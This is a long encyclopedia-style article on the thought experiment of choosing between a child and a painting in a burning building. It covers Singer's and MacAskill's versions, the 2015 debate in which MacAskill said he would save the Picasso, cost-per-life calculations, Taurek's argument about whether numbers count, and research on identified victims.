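# The child or the painting in a burning building

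## Two versions of the case and where they came from

The child or the painting in a burning building is a thought experiment in moral philosophy. A rescuer finds a person, usually a child, and a valuable painting in a fire and has time to save only one. Writers on charity tell the story in two versions that support opposite conclusions.

In the art version, the painting matters only as a work of art, and almost everyone says the rescuer should save the child. The teller then asks why the same people see nothing wrong in giving money to a museum when a health charity could have used it to keep children alive. In the sale version, the rescuer may sell the painting and spend the money on saving many more children elsewhere. Saving the painting would now save more lives, so the question becomes whether doing the most good can require leaving a child to die. People who want donors to think harder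 about where their money goes tell the art version. Their critics used the sale version to embarrass them, and at least one of the people targeted accepted the conclusion that the rescuer should save the painting.

### The ideas behind the case

Both versions belong to an argument about effective altruism, the project and movement of using evidence and reasoning to benefit others as much as possible with given resources. Its organisations include GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away a tenth of their income. Effective altruists typically accept impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever and wherever the people are. Impartiality in this sense doesn't require treating everybody alike. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the movement, explained in the Stanford Social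 Innovation Review in 2013 that if a sum of money can cure either one person's pneumonia or another's mild headache, it should be spent on the pneumonia, and if it can cure either one person or ten people of blindness, it should be spent on the ten.

Comparing a painting with a life also requires the cost per life saved, an estimate of how much people must give to a charity, on average, to prevent one death. In the 2019 edition of *The Life You Can Save*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer used $2,041, GiveWell's median estimate for a programme of preventive malaria treatment. In *When, exactly, should we prioritize the arts over saving lives?*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) put the figure for the Against Malaria Foundation at about $5,000. These are averages, so a donor who gives $5,000 cannot identify the child who would otherwise have died. They also vary between charities and years,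 by enough to change the answer in one of the cases below.

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Utilitarianism, its most familiar form, measures those results in well-being. In the fire case, a consequentialist compares how things will go for everyone after each choice. That the child is within earshot, or that bystanders would be horrified, matters only to the extent that it changes the results.

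### Godwin's fire

The case has a precursor in *Political Justice* (1793), in which the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a burning room from which a rescuer can save only one of two people. One is Archbishop Fénelon, the French churchman and writer, who is about to compose his *Télémaque*, and the other is a chambermaid. Godwin chose Fénelon because the book would benefit thousands, and he gave the same answer even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's own mother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* describes his position as a strong form of "first order impartiality", which means that he asked people to be impartial in each thing they do, and not only in choosing the general rules they live by.

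Godwin's fire has no painting, but it already has the structure of the sale version, in which one person in the fire is passed over to help a larger number of people far away. It fits the art version less neatly. Godwin favours Fénelon because of a work of literature, and he thought the good it would do its readers was worth a servant's life.

### The painting as art

Singer's version is set in a museum and appears in the first edition of *The Life You Can Save* (2009), where he called philanthropy for the arts "morally dubious" in a world like the present one. In 2004 the Metropolitan Museum in New York had spent $45 million on a Madonna and Child by the early Renaissance painter Duccio. Singer estimated that the same money would pay for cataract operations for nearly a million blind people. He asked whether, if the museum were on fire, anyone would think it right to save the Duccio rather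 than a child. James Panero quoted the question in a July 2009 essay for *City Journal* and objected that arts organisations have a record of serving the poor and employ many workers. The Center for Artistic Activism excerpted the essay.

In the 2019 edition, Singer kept the fire but changed the painting to Manet's *Spring*, for which the J. Paul Getty Museum had reportedly paid more than $65 million in 2014. Singer calculated that this sum could have restored the sight of 1.3 million people at $50 an operation, or saved 31,847 children at $2,041 a life. He introduces the fire straight after these figures and adds that it threatens "just one child".

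Singer's argument is stronger than it first looks, because a fire destroys a painting permanently, while a purchase only moves it. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Early Renaissance Masterpiece by Duccio Acquired by Metropolitan Museum* (2004) described the panel as the last known Duccio in private hands, so if the museum hadn't bought it, it would presumably have stayed in somebody's house. If a child outweighs the permanent loss of a masterpiece, a child should certainly outweigh the public's loss of access to one.

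MacAskill's version, in the 2013 article, is more modest about the art and less modest about the people. A passer-by finds a burning building with no one else around. A family of five is trapped in a bedroom. Next door, a small garage belonging to an art museum is also on fire, and inside it is a single painting worth $20,000. The passer-by saves the painting and explains, "I'm just really passionate about the arts." MacAskill takes it that everyone will think this person has made a mistake about what is of value. He then asks how the case differs from that of a donor who gives $20,000 to a gallery when a charity could have saved several strangers' lives with it. Set out in steps, the argument from analogy runs as follows:

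1. It is wrong to save a $20,000 painting and let a family die.
2. A donor who gives $20,000 to a gallery, when the money could have saved several lives, also secures some art at the cost of several lives.
3. The fire is more vivid than the choice between charities, but vividness makes no moral difference.
4. Unless somebody can find another difference that does matter, the donor has made the same kind of mistake as the passer-by.

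MacAskill was answering Ken Berger and Robert Penna of Charity Navigator, an American charity-rating organisation, who had called the comparison of charities across causes "moralistic" and "elitist". When he wrote to ask what they meant, they accepted a summary of their view as the claim that nobody can weigh one person's interests against another's. The fire is a strong objection to that view, because anyone who holds it has no grounds for saying that the family's interest in staying alive outweighs the museumgoers' interest in seeing one more picture. Penna also argued that a donor's choice of cause is a matter of conscience and nobody else's business. MacAskill replied that conscience settles matters that affect only the people choosing, and a donation affects whoever would have received it.

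The argument is open to attack at the fourth step because that step amounts to a challenge to find the missing difference, and critics have offered several.

Some defend the value of art itself. Singer said in the Princeton Alumni Weekly that he is "not against art", and that the sums museums spend on artworks have little to do with encouraging creativity. He has also contrasted a $100 million purchase with cataract surgery for two million people. In a letter to the magazine, *Charitable Giving*, a former president of the University of Chicago replied that people given sight should also learn to read and to appreciate beauty, and that paying for that might be a moral obligation too. It is true that a good life takes more than health, but as a reply to Singer this gets the order wrong, since the two million people cannot enjoy a picture until they have had the surgery.

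The critic Becca Rothfeld put the point more sharply in 2025, in a *Washington Post* review of *Death in a Shallow Pond*, David Edmonds's book on Singer's best-known thought experiment and the movement that grew from it. Nobody dies from not reading Proust, she wrote, but many people lead "hollower and shallower lives" because the arts are so inaccessible. She asked whether we should merely save as many lives as possible or also try to enrich them. Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to effective altruism, replied that the words "merely" and "also" obscure the tradeoff. He argued that moving money from malaria nets to the arts means more children die, about one for every $5,000, and that anyone who favours the move should say so. He complained that he had never seen a critic of effective altruism admit this and then defend the choice. He did not claim that saving lives must always come first,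 and he now ranks work on reducing the risk of global catastrophe above saving individual lives.

Chappell is right about the trade-off, which Rothfeld's question leaves out. He is less fair when he suggests that she thinks some lives are too shallow to be worth saving, a view that does not appear in the passage he quotes. The essayist in The Forward's *How Many Lives Is a Da Vinci Masterpiece Worth?* admits the trade-off, granting that on Singer's reasoning most of us choose art and culture over life every day and adding, "I know I do." But admitting the choice does not defend it. Rothfeld's best defence would probably be that a society should keep some share of its resources for art even while preventable deaths continue. That claim is about the whole budget, though, and MacAskill's donor is deciding about one gift.

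Another defence of art is that nobody can foresee its effects. ArtReview's *Why Effective Altruists Fear Art* says that we do not know how the future will receive what we do, and that this is the beauty of art. A reader commenting on MacAskill's article had already answered this argument by saying that if the painting might inspire many people to do good, so might any member of the family.

*Fire at the Louvre*, a teaching case from the National High School Ethics Bowl, makes the choice harder by making the art greater. A curator can rescue either an unconscious visitor or the *Mona Lisa*, which about six million people come to see every year. MacAskill's comparison between a family's lives and a view of one more picture is easy because the interest in seeing the picture is so slight. But the slight interests of six million people a year, over centuries, add up to a lot. A strict utilitarian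 might have to save the *Mona Lisa* as art, not to sell it. Most people would still save the visitor, which suggests that they don't decide by adding up interests.

Other objections concern the rescuer's situation. One reader told MacAskill to add the words "but you can hear a siren" and let the passer-by explain that he thought someone else was coming for the family. This makes the case less clear and closer to charity, where there are always other donors. But the siren excuses the passer-by only if the fire engine will arrive in time. Singer describes a case in which some of the other people who could help don't. Ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults are standing around it. Five of the adults each pull out a child, and the other five stroll away. Each rescuer has done a fair share, but five children are still in the water, and Singer thinks it is obvious that the rescuers must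 go back in. His book reports that 5.4 million children under five died in 2017, more than half of them from conditions that simple and affordable measures could prevent or treat, so other donors have evidently not dealt with the problem.

Another reader suggested that the distinction lies in what we should demand of one another. A social norm that onlookers must save the family works well, but a norm that donors must always choose the best charity might demand so much that it put people off giving. This seems the most promising of the proposed differences, although it bears more on what to say to the donor than on which gift does more good. MacAskill half accepted it, at least in tone. He told the readers that saving a painting from a fire is brave and important, and that calling one act better than another does not make the other bad.

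The most common complaint is that real choices are never so stark. In a *New York Times* article of August 2013, Singer compared giving $100,000 towards a museum's expansion with giving it to prevent the eye disease trachoma. At about $100 for each person spared years of failing sight, the second gift would protect a thousand people. Dobrzynski (2013), in *Peter Singer Says*, called the article "really threatening (to museums)". Laura Zucker of the Los Angeles County Arts Commission, in a response published by Americans for the Arts, asked how the calculation would change if the trachoma charity failed to reach the neediest patients while the museum hired local people, who could then afford health insurance. It might change a great deal, but Zucker is still comparing the two gifts by what they do for people's health, which is the method that MacAskill and Singer recommend. Answering her objection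 requires better figures, and MacAskill had conceded that some comparisons, such as a choice between one's spouse and one's child, are too hard to make.

One reader asked why the argument should stop at galleries, and proposed that Oxford University sell its assets and give the proceeds to the poor. MacAskill replied that a donor decides only where the next gift should go, given what everyone else already gives, not how the world divides its money.

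### The price of the painting

The most damaging comment on the Stanford Social Innovation Review article argued that a utilitarian ought to save the painting, sell it, and spend the $20,000 on the best causes available, since that sum "can save more than five lives". The reader who posted it called this a reductio of the whole enterprise, meaning a proof that its principles lead to an absurd conclusion. Kwame Anthony Appiah had made a similar point about Singer's drowning child, arguing that the rescuer could sell his suit instead of ruining it in the pond.

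If the painting sells for *P* and the cost per life saved is *c*, the sale saves *P*/*c* lives on average. This is more than directly rescuing *n* people would save whenever *P*/*c* is greater than *n*. For MacAskill's family of five and his $20,000 painting, the break-even cost is $4,000 a life.

| Painting | Price | People in the fire | Lives saved at $2,041 each | Lives saved at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
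| The painting in MacAskill's garage | $20,000 | 5 | about 10 | 4 |
| The Duccio | $45 million | 1 | about 22,000 | 9,000 |
| The Manet | $65 million | 1 | about 31,800 | 13,000 |

Whether the supposedly obvious truth holds therefore depends on the year and the charity. At the lower figure, saving the painting would save about twice as many lives as saving the family, and at the higher figure it would save slightly fewer. For the Duccio and the Manet, the result is the same at either figure. Singer gives the number of children that the price of the Manet would save, then asks whether anyone would carry the Manet out before a single child. By his figures, a rescuer who was free to sell the painting would save more children by doing so.

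The rescuer is not free to sell the painting, because the Manet belongs to the Getty and the picture in the garage also belongs to a museum. The sale version therefore needs to stipulate that the rescuer may sell the painting and keep the money. Someone could then consistently save the family in one story and the painting in the other, since both answers put lives ahead of art. But MacAskill starts from the conviction that the passer-by must save the family, and treats it as a judgement about the relative worth of lives and pictures. If most people would still save the family when selling the picture could save ten other lives, their conviction is not simply a judgement about worth. It depends partly on the family being there in the fire, so it gives less support to a conclusion about donors, who have nobody in front of them.

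### The debate of 2015

The sale version became famous through a public debate in London in late 2015. Intelligence Squared organised the event, *Effective Altruism: A Better Way to Lead an Ethical Life*, and keeps a roughly 85-minute recording on its website. The movement's own notice, *Intelligence Sqared debates effective altruism* (2015), is dated 30 November. MacAskill, whose book *Doing Good Better* was new, appeared with Giles Fraser, a parish priest and newspaper columnist, and Kamal Ahmed of the BBC chaired. Fraser's general position was that people are not algorithms and that their attachments are part of who they are. On this view, someone who could either console a bereaved friend or spend those hours earning money for charity should go to the friend.

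According to HuffPost UK's *We Need to Completely Rethink the Way We Give to Charity* (2015), Fraser asked whether, in a fire, you would save a child in one room from certain death or a Picasso in another, "which you could then sell for a fortune" to save thousands of children in the developing world. At $5,000 a life, saving two thousand children would cost $10 million. Fraser meant the question as an objection. He also warned that if effective altruism stops engaging people's sympathies, they will give less, and then it will not be effective. MacAskill answered, "So yes, I would save the Picasso," and granted that it sounds weird. He argued that sympathy should extend to the children who are out of sight.

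Ahmed's own account, the BBC's *What's the best way for Zuckerberg to give away his billions?*, differs a little. He opens with the burning building, asks which choice would "do the most good", and reports MacAskill as arguing that it would be "perfectly 'good'" to save the Picasso and spend the proceeds on malaria nets. He leaves out Fraser's part in raising the case. A person could accept that an act does the most good but reject the claims that it is a perfectly good thing to do and that MacAskill himself would do it. More than 600 people attended, some paying up to £30. At the end Ahmed asked how many had changed their minds about how to approach giving, and he estimated that at least half put up their hands. He was asking about the whole evening, so the show of hands is little evidence of how the audience received the Picasso argument.

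Later retellings often credit the case to *Doing Good Better*, but the two accounts of the evening are better evidence, and neither traces the Picasso to the book. Ahmed's article may have contributed to the confusion, since it introduces MacAskill as the book's author directly after setting the puzzle. A year later, tutor2u's *Save the baby or the painting?!* (2016), a classroom activity for business students, presented the case as "courtesy of" MacAskill, again identified him as the book's author, and turned the child into a baby. At the same debate, MacAskill told a burning-building story of his own, which has no painting. It compares giving away a tenth of one's income to saving a child from a burning building every year for the rest of one's life, which would make anyone a hero.

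Fraser returned to the subject in a later column, with a bag of cash in place of the painting. Barbara Foster replied in The Guardian that effective altruism does not require anyone to rescue the cash before the child, because it is a commitment about how to use charitable giving and is not the same as utilitarianism. The cash makes it easier to see that the rescuer in the sale version is choosing between one child and the means of saving others, and that the painting's artistic value plays no part in the choice.

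## The argument for saving the painting and selling it

MacAskill's answer to Fraser took him one sentence. Written out in full, the argument behind it has six premises:

1. The rescuer can get either the child or the painting out of the fire, but not both.
2. The rescuer can sell the painting and will give the money to a charity that prevents deaths.
3. The gift would prevent many deaths that would otherwise happen.
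4. Every life counts equally.
5. When lives count equally, saving more of them is better than saving fewer.
6. Nothing else in the case matters enough to change the result.

Therefore the rescuer should save the painting.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims, which whoever tells the story can stipulate, and premises 4 to 6 are moral claims. Premise 6 is the broadest, because it rules out everything from a duty of rescue to doubts about the sort of person who could walk past the child. It also connects the claim about which choice saves more lives to the claim about what the rescuer should do. A contributor to a 2020 online thread, *Questions for Will MacAskill’s fireside chat in EAGxAPAC this weekend*, noticed the gap between those two claims. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism does not require anyone to break a moral constraint for the greater good, so the contributor asked whether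 effective altruism entails saving the Picasso or whether MacAskill had only meant that saving it would be morally better.

### The arithmetic

If a $5,000 donation saves one life, selling a $50 million painting and donating the proceeds would save 10,000 people. The plan may fail because smoke ruins the canvas, no one buys it, or the rescuer decides not to donate the money. Even so, saving the painting saves more lives on average than saving the child if the chance that both the sale and the donation go through is greater than 1 in 10,000. With a 1 per cent chance of success, the plan would save 100 lives on average.

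This calculation assumes that the rescuer should go by expected lives saved, which is the number of lives multiplied by the chance of saving them. That is easy to accept when the plan will probably work, but much harder when the chance of success is barely high enough to favor the painting. With a success rate of 1 in 5,000, the painting still has an expected value of two lives, but in 4,999 cases out of 5,000 the child dies and nobody is saved. Defenders of saving the painting don't need to rely on such low odds, because a genuine Picasso with a clear title is not hard to sell.

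The $5,000 figure is close to current estimates. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives an average cost per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for malaria nets. At those prices, $50 million would save between about 9,100 and 14,300 people. Charities could also use that much money. GiveWell directed $427 million to charities in 2025 (GiveWell 2026). According to its *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, one grant of $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo should prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, or about one per $4,100.

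The cost of saving a life will probably rise. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, concedes that each further dollar does less good because funders take the best opportunities first. But the cost would have to rise ten-thousandfold before selling a $50 million painting would save only one life.

The result is different in MacAskill's garage example, where the break-even cost is $4,000 a life. When he published it, GiveWell's estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation was just under $2,300, according to *Some reservations about Singer's child-in-the-pond argument*, a post by a former GiveWell analyst. At that price, the reader who told MacAskill to sell the painting was right about the numbers. For each estimate, the table shows how likely the sale and gift must be to succeed to match the rescue of all five people.

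| Cost per life saved | Lives saved by $20,000 | Chance of success needed to match a family of five |
|---|---|---|
| $2,300 | 8.7 | 57.5% |
| $3,400 | 5.9 | 85% |
| $3,500 | 5.7 | 87.5% |
| $4,000 | 5 | 100% |
| $5,000 | 4 | the sale cannot match it |
| $5,500 | 3.6 | the sale cannot match it |

GiveWell's current figures therefore favour saving the painting if the money goes to vitamin A, produce a tie if it goes to malaria medicine, and favour saving the family if it goes to nets. But the estimates are too imprecise to support these distinctions. GiveWell's guide to its methods (2021, revised 2025) says that it rounds the cost per life up to the nearest $500 because its models cannot distinguish differences of a few hundred dollars. Costs also vary within a single programme. In March 2024 GiveWell made two grants for the same malaria medicine, one in Borno, Nigeria, at around $3,500 a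 life and the other in Togo at $6,500. Selling the painting in the garage would save more people than rescuing the family if the money went to Borno, but if it went to Togo it would save only about three people, far fewer than the family.

Such estimates may also tend to be too optimistic. In 2012 Alexander Berger, then a GiveWell analyst speaking for himself, said he did not believe that $1,600, the estimate at the time, would save anything close to one life. He argued that researchers tend to run trials where conditions are most promising, and that the most striking estimates are the most likely to be wrong. The official figure has since more than doubled, though much of the increase may reflect changes in costs and methods. These doubts do not affect the argument for saving the Picasso, but they do mean that nobody could responsibly leave five people in a fire based on the $20,000 calculation.

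### Whose painting, and whose money

Selling the painting would be theft unless the story stipulates that the rescuer may sell it. No reputable dealer would handle a stolen picture, but even a thief who got one per cent of the value of a $50 million painting would have $500,000, enough to save a hundred people. The objection to theft therefore has to be moral rather than practical. If the lives at stake outweigh that objection, then by the same reasoning people should also steal paintings from galleries that are not on fire. A consequentialist can reply that a habit of stealing for charity would do great harm in the long run, by making property insecure and charities hated. That is plausible, but it also counts against stealing from a burning house.

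Suppose instead that the rescuer already owned the painting. The rescuer could then have sold it last week, when no child was in danger, and the argument would have given an equally strong reason to do so. If the painting is insured for its full value, the rescuer can save the child, let the painting burn, and donate the insurance money. An owner has the clearest right to sell the painting, but is also the person most likely to be able to save both the child and the people the money would help. The sale version therefore poses a dilemma only if the painting is uninsured and becomes the rescuer's property at the moment of rescue.

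The sale's effect also depends on what the buyer would otherwise have done with the money. If the Picasso burns, its would-be buyer still has $50 million. A collector would probably spend it on another picture, and the effect would then depend on what that picture's seller did with the money. If the buyer would have given a fraction *f* of the money to equally good charities, the sale saves only (1 − *f*) × 10,000 additional lives. Even if the buyer would have given away half, saving the painting would save thousands more lives. With the $20,000 painting, at $2,300 a life, rescuing the family saves more lives if the buyer would have given away more than about 43 per cent.

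Once a gift reaches a charity, it can also change where other money goes, which GiveWell calls "funging". If a donor gives $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was about to fund, GiveWell can send $50 of its own to malaria nets instead. The gift still does good, though perhaps less per dollar, because it in effect funds the next programme on GiveWell's list. GiveWell tries to account for charities displacing money from governments and other funders, but its published averages don't include these shifts in its own funding.

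Removing all these complications is legitimate when testing a principle, but it makes the case a poor guide to conduct. Someone in a real burning house has seconds to decide and cannot find out who owns the painting, whether it is insured, what it would sell for or who would buy it. The painting is also almost never the rescuer's to sell, so a firm habit of saving the child would very rarely be a mistake, even by the standards of someone who cares only about how many lives are saved.

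### The Picasso as a doorstop

MacAskill defended his answer on the American writer Sam Harris's podcast in 2016, using a version of the case that replaces the sale with a second fire. The child and the Picasso are in one burning building, and a hundred children are trapped in another. The rescuer can use the Picasso to prop open a door so that the hundred can escape. Most people who hear this version will agree that the rescuer should take the painting, even though it means leaving one child behind.

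The comparison answers a bad objection, that it is monstrous to save a Picasso and let a child die. This sounds monstrous because it suggests that the rescuer preferred the Picasso. In the door case he plainly didn't, and he would have used a plank if he had found one. Using a valuable object to save people does not insult the person left behind. The case also supports premise 5, since the only reason to choose the second building is that more children are inside it. And it makes ownership look less important, because few people would ask whose painting it was before wedging it in a doorway.

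But the hundred children are in a fire too. They are close by, they will die within minutes, and the rescuer will see them come out. The children whom the sale would help are in another country, most are in no immediate danger, and nobody will ever know which of them the money saved. The rescuer can reach them only through a buyer, a charity and a supply chain. If any of these differences matters morally, selling the painting can be wrong even if using it as a doorstop is right, and the analogy gives no reason to think that they are all irrelevant. A defender of the painting could reply by changing the example in small steps, moving the second building across town, then abroad, then replacing the door with a locksmith who charges a fee. Critics would have to say at which step the answer changes. They may find that hard, but small steps can still add up to a large difference.

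MacAskill also said that the conclusion seems strange because the world is strange. This is a fair explanation of some of the discomfort. People learn their moral reactions in situations where carrying an object out of a house cannot save ten thousand people, and it is odd that one canvas can now sell for enough money to do so. Still, the remark explains the strangeness only to someone who already accepts the conclusion. Someone could defend almost any repugnant result the same way, so the remark adds little to the case for saving the painting.

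### Whether the numbers count

The American philosopher John Taurek denied that saving more people is better, other things being equal. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines six people who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth each. Taurek argues that if David owned the drug, he could take it all without wronging anyone, and if somebody told him that five deaths are a worse thing than one, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" Taurek then argues that an outsider may take David's side, so a friend who owned the drug could give it all to David. He reasons that a real obligation to save the five wouldn't lapse merely because the owner likes David, and concludes that nobody without a special duty to the five is obliged to save them.

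If all six people are strangers, Taurek would flip a coin to give each an even chance, and he would do the same with fifty on one side. But if a fire threatened six objects of equal value, five in one room and one in another, he would save the five because together they are worth five times as much to him. He argues that objects have value for the people who care about them, while a person's death matters chiefly because of what that person loses, and no one loses more than one life.

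In the sale version, then, each of the ten thousand distant children stands to lose the same as the child in the fire. Taurek also thought it mattered greatly who owns the resource. He accepted that a Coast Guard captain may have to sail to the larger of two stranded groups, but he derived that duty from an agreement among the ship's owners. If the rescuer may keep the painting, it resembles the privately owned drug, and on Taurek's view the distant children have no claim on it. But he offers little comfort to people who find MacAskill's answer appalling, because on his approach a rescuer with no special concern for anyone would toss a coin between the child and the Picasso, which few of Fraser's sympathisers would do.

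Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejected Taurek's inference from what a victim may do to what an outsider may do. Suppose an outsider can easily save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek held that if the second stranger may keep his arm rather than save the first stranger's life, the outsider may save the arm for him. But the second stranger would have to give up his own arm to save the life, while the outsider would give up nothing. People may be allowed to refuse great sacrifices even if bystanders may not ignore how much others stand to lose. Likewise, the child in the fire need not agree to die for ten thousand strangers, but that doesn't allow the rescuer to disregard them.

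*Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) grants Taurek that one person's loss doesn't grow when other people suffer the same loss. It argues that the outcome may still be worse in another way when five people suffer it, because the additional people's losses should surely count for something. This seems right, though a follower of Taurek will say that it assumes what Taurek denies. Everyday practice doesn't settle the matter either. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, MacAskill appealed to emergency-room nurses, who treat heart attacks before coughs. But the nurses are comparing one patient's need with another's, which is the kind of comparison Taurek recommends, without adding different patients' needs together.

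A more awkward problem appears in Taurek's first footnote. Suppose a rescuer can save Ann, Ann and Bob, or Carl. Taurek has no reason to prefer Ann to Carl, or Carl to Ann and Bob together. So a rescuer who was about to save Ann and Bob could switch to Carl, and then to Ann alone. Taurek could not fault either switch, yet Bob would die needlessly. Taurek admitted that it was not obvious how his view would handle overlapping groups. *Don't Count on Taurek* likewise contends that the view leads to inconsistent choices. Taurek could answer that having no reason to prefer either of two outcomes is different from thinking them equally good, but he would still need a rule that forbids the second switch.

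The most ambitious reply, *Save the Five*, tries to persuade Taurek's followers from a premise they already accept, that a rescuer who can improve one person's chance of survival without affecting anyone else should do so. *Saving People and Flipping Coins* (Bradley 2009) had started from the same premise. Suppose the roll of a die has sent one of six people to a small island and the other five to a big one, and the rescuer doesn't know who is where. For each person separately, the rescuer can choose a plan that saves that person if they are on the small island, a one-in-six chance, or a plan that saves them if they are on the big island, a five-in-six chance. That makes 64 combinations. In all but one, somebody has the worse chance and could be given the better one without affecting anyone else. The exception gives all six people the better chance, and it amounts to sending the rescue ship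 to the big island and saving five.

Followers of Taurek can reply that the duty to save the five no longer holds once the rescuer knows who is on which island. *Save the Five* argues that a name, a photograph or a place in an alphabetical list seems too trivial to cancel that duty. Detailed knowledge of someone's life might be enough, but a rescuer does not have that about a stranger at a window. The paper concludes that we should still help the greater number in cases involving strangers, including when we distribute aid to people far away.

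The argument fits the burning building less closely than the islands. If the rescuer knew only that one of 10,001 children was in the fire and the rest were at risk of malaria, saving the painting would give each child the best odds. But a real rescuer knows that the child in a London house was never likely to need a malaria net. Taurek made a similar point about an island where most people live in the north. The few in the south would see that a policy of always saving the larger group does not offer them an equal chance. Still, this objection applies to one way of justifying the preference for larger numbers, and Parfit's criticism of Taurek does not depend on that justification.

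In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor takes a middle position, holding that numbers matter but don't always require saving the larger group. Someone could therefore accept premise 5 and still save the child. Whatever consideration favors the child might have to outweigh only three or four extra lives if the painting is worth $20,000, but it would have to outweigh about ten thousand if the painting is the Picasso.

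## Whether a child in front of you has a stronger claim than distant strangers

The child in the fire differs from the people the money would save in at least four ways. The child is near the rescuer, is an identified victim (a particular person known to be in danger), will almost certainly die without help, and has nobody else to rely on. The sale version combines these differences, so we can't tell from it what causes a strong feeling that the child comes first. Varying them one at a time helps identify the cause.

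Suppose a guard in London is watching a camera feed from a burning warehouse in Lagos. He has time to press only one of two buttons. One unlocks the door for a trapped child, and the other closes a steel shutter around a painting he is free to sell. The child is thousands of miles away, but leaving her seems no easier to justify than if she were in front of him. Distance usually matters because it makes help slower and less certain, but it has neither effect here.

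A rescuer might hear someone knocking behind a door in the burning building but be unable to tell who it is. Few people would think that being out of sight weakens this person's claim, and a rescuer seldom knows the name even of a child at a window. So if being identified matters, it must be because a particular person is already in danger, rather than because the rescuer knows a name or a face.

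Changing the level of danger has a much larger effect. If the fire is in a far wing and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the child before the fire brigade does, taking the painting looks sensible, even with the child calling from the window.

The child's dependence on the rescuer also matters, since a second rescuer already on the stairs would free the first to fetch the painting. But nobody else can fetch the painting either, so if the rescuer leaves it, about ten thousand people will die whom no one else was going to save. Still, none of the people the painting could help protect from malaria can know in advance that their own life depends on the rescuer, as the child's does, and most of them would never have caught a fatal case. Much of the apparent difference in dependence is therefore a difference in how likely each person is to die without help.

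### What donors give to identified victims

Psychologists have tried to separate some of these features by studying donations. For *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania $5 each to complete an unrelated survey. Each person then received a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One letter had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa. People gave an average of $2.83 in response to the letter about Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics.

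Half the participants had first read a short lesson on this tendency. They gave Rokia only $1.36, but did not give significantly more to the statistical victims. In a further experiment with 159 people, donations averaged $2.38 for Rokia, $1.14 for the statistical victims, and $1.43 when the letter about Rokia also included the statistics. Learning about millions of other hungry people apparently made donors less generous to her.

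Nearness can't explain these results, because Rokia was as far from Pennsylvania as the others were. But her letter differed from the statistical one in several ways, since it had a photograph, a name and a story about a single child. An earlier field experiment, which Small and colleagues describe, used letters with fewer differences. People were asked to give to Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, and read either that the family who would get a house "has been selected" or that it "will be selected". Neither letter identified the family. People gave more when the charity had already chosen, which suggests that a particular victim can attract help even when the donor knows nothing about them, as with the person behind the door.

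Later evidence makes the effect look very small, if it exists at all. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. The effect was reliable mainly in particular conditions, such as when a request for money came with a photograph of a single poor child. One of the largest studies in the set, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. After correcting for this, they estimated a correlation of 0.002.

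Maier and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Rokia's letter. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. The kind of victim explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in responses at the upper end of their margin of error. Other researchers repeated a related experiment with 1,835 Americans, about sick children who needed an expensive drug. They too found that identifying the children made no detectable difference to how much people said they would give.

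These studies weaken a common objection to the child's claim, that people favour the child only because of the identified-victim effect. If a name and a photograph barely affect giving, the reaction to the fire probably has another source. But the studies measure small donations, mostly to people far away, so they don't show that a passer-by would be indifferent to a child at a window.

Even a large effect would not settle what the rescuer ought to do. Small and colleagues point out that their results show donors are inconsistent but not which amount is correct, so donors could become consistent by giving Rokia less or by giving the others more. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (Daniels, 2012) says that people also think they have stronger obligations to identified victims. This is a moral belief as well as a pattern of giving, so it needs a moral argument.

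### The argument from individual risk

The best argument for the child starts from contractualism, a view associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which holds that an act is right if it can be justified to each person it affects. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and different people's objections can't be added together. An injury to one person can therefore outweigh any number of headaches, because no one with a headache has as strong an objection as the injured person.

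Johann Frick extended this view to risk, holding that the strength of people's claims depends on their own prospects before anyone acts. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains Frick's position before criticising it. Frick's main example is a miner called Jones, who will die in a collapsed shaft unless his employer pays for an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The safety work would be expected to save two lives, but Frick would rescue Jones. On his view, Jones's claim is clearly stronger than any one worker's claim to have their risk cut by two percentage points, and the workers' claims can't be added together.

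The argument gives the child in the fire a large advantage. Suppose selling the painting would pay for malaria nets that prevent 10,000 deaths among 10 million people. If the benefit is spread evenly, each person's risk of death falls by 1 in 1,000. The child's risk falls from nearly 100 per cent to nearly zero. The child's claim is therefore about a thousand times stronger than any other individual's, and if people's claims can't be added together, it doesn't matter that ten million people have weaker ones.

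This defence applies equally to the child in Lagos and the person behind the door, because it doesn't rely on distance, faces or sympathy. It can also explain why someone might use the Picasso to prop open a door for a hundred children but refuse to sell it to help ten thousand. Each of the hundred faces almost certain death, so each has as strong a claim as the first child, and Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally strong claims. The people who would receive nets have much weaker claims, so there is no tie for their numbers to break.

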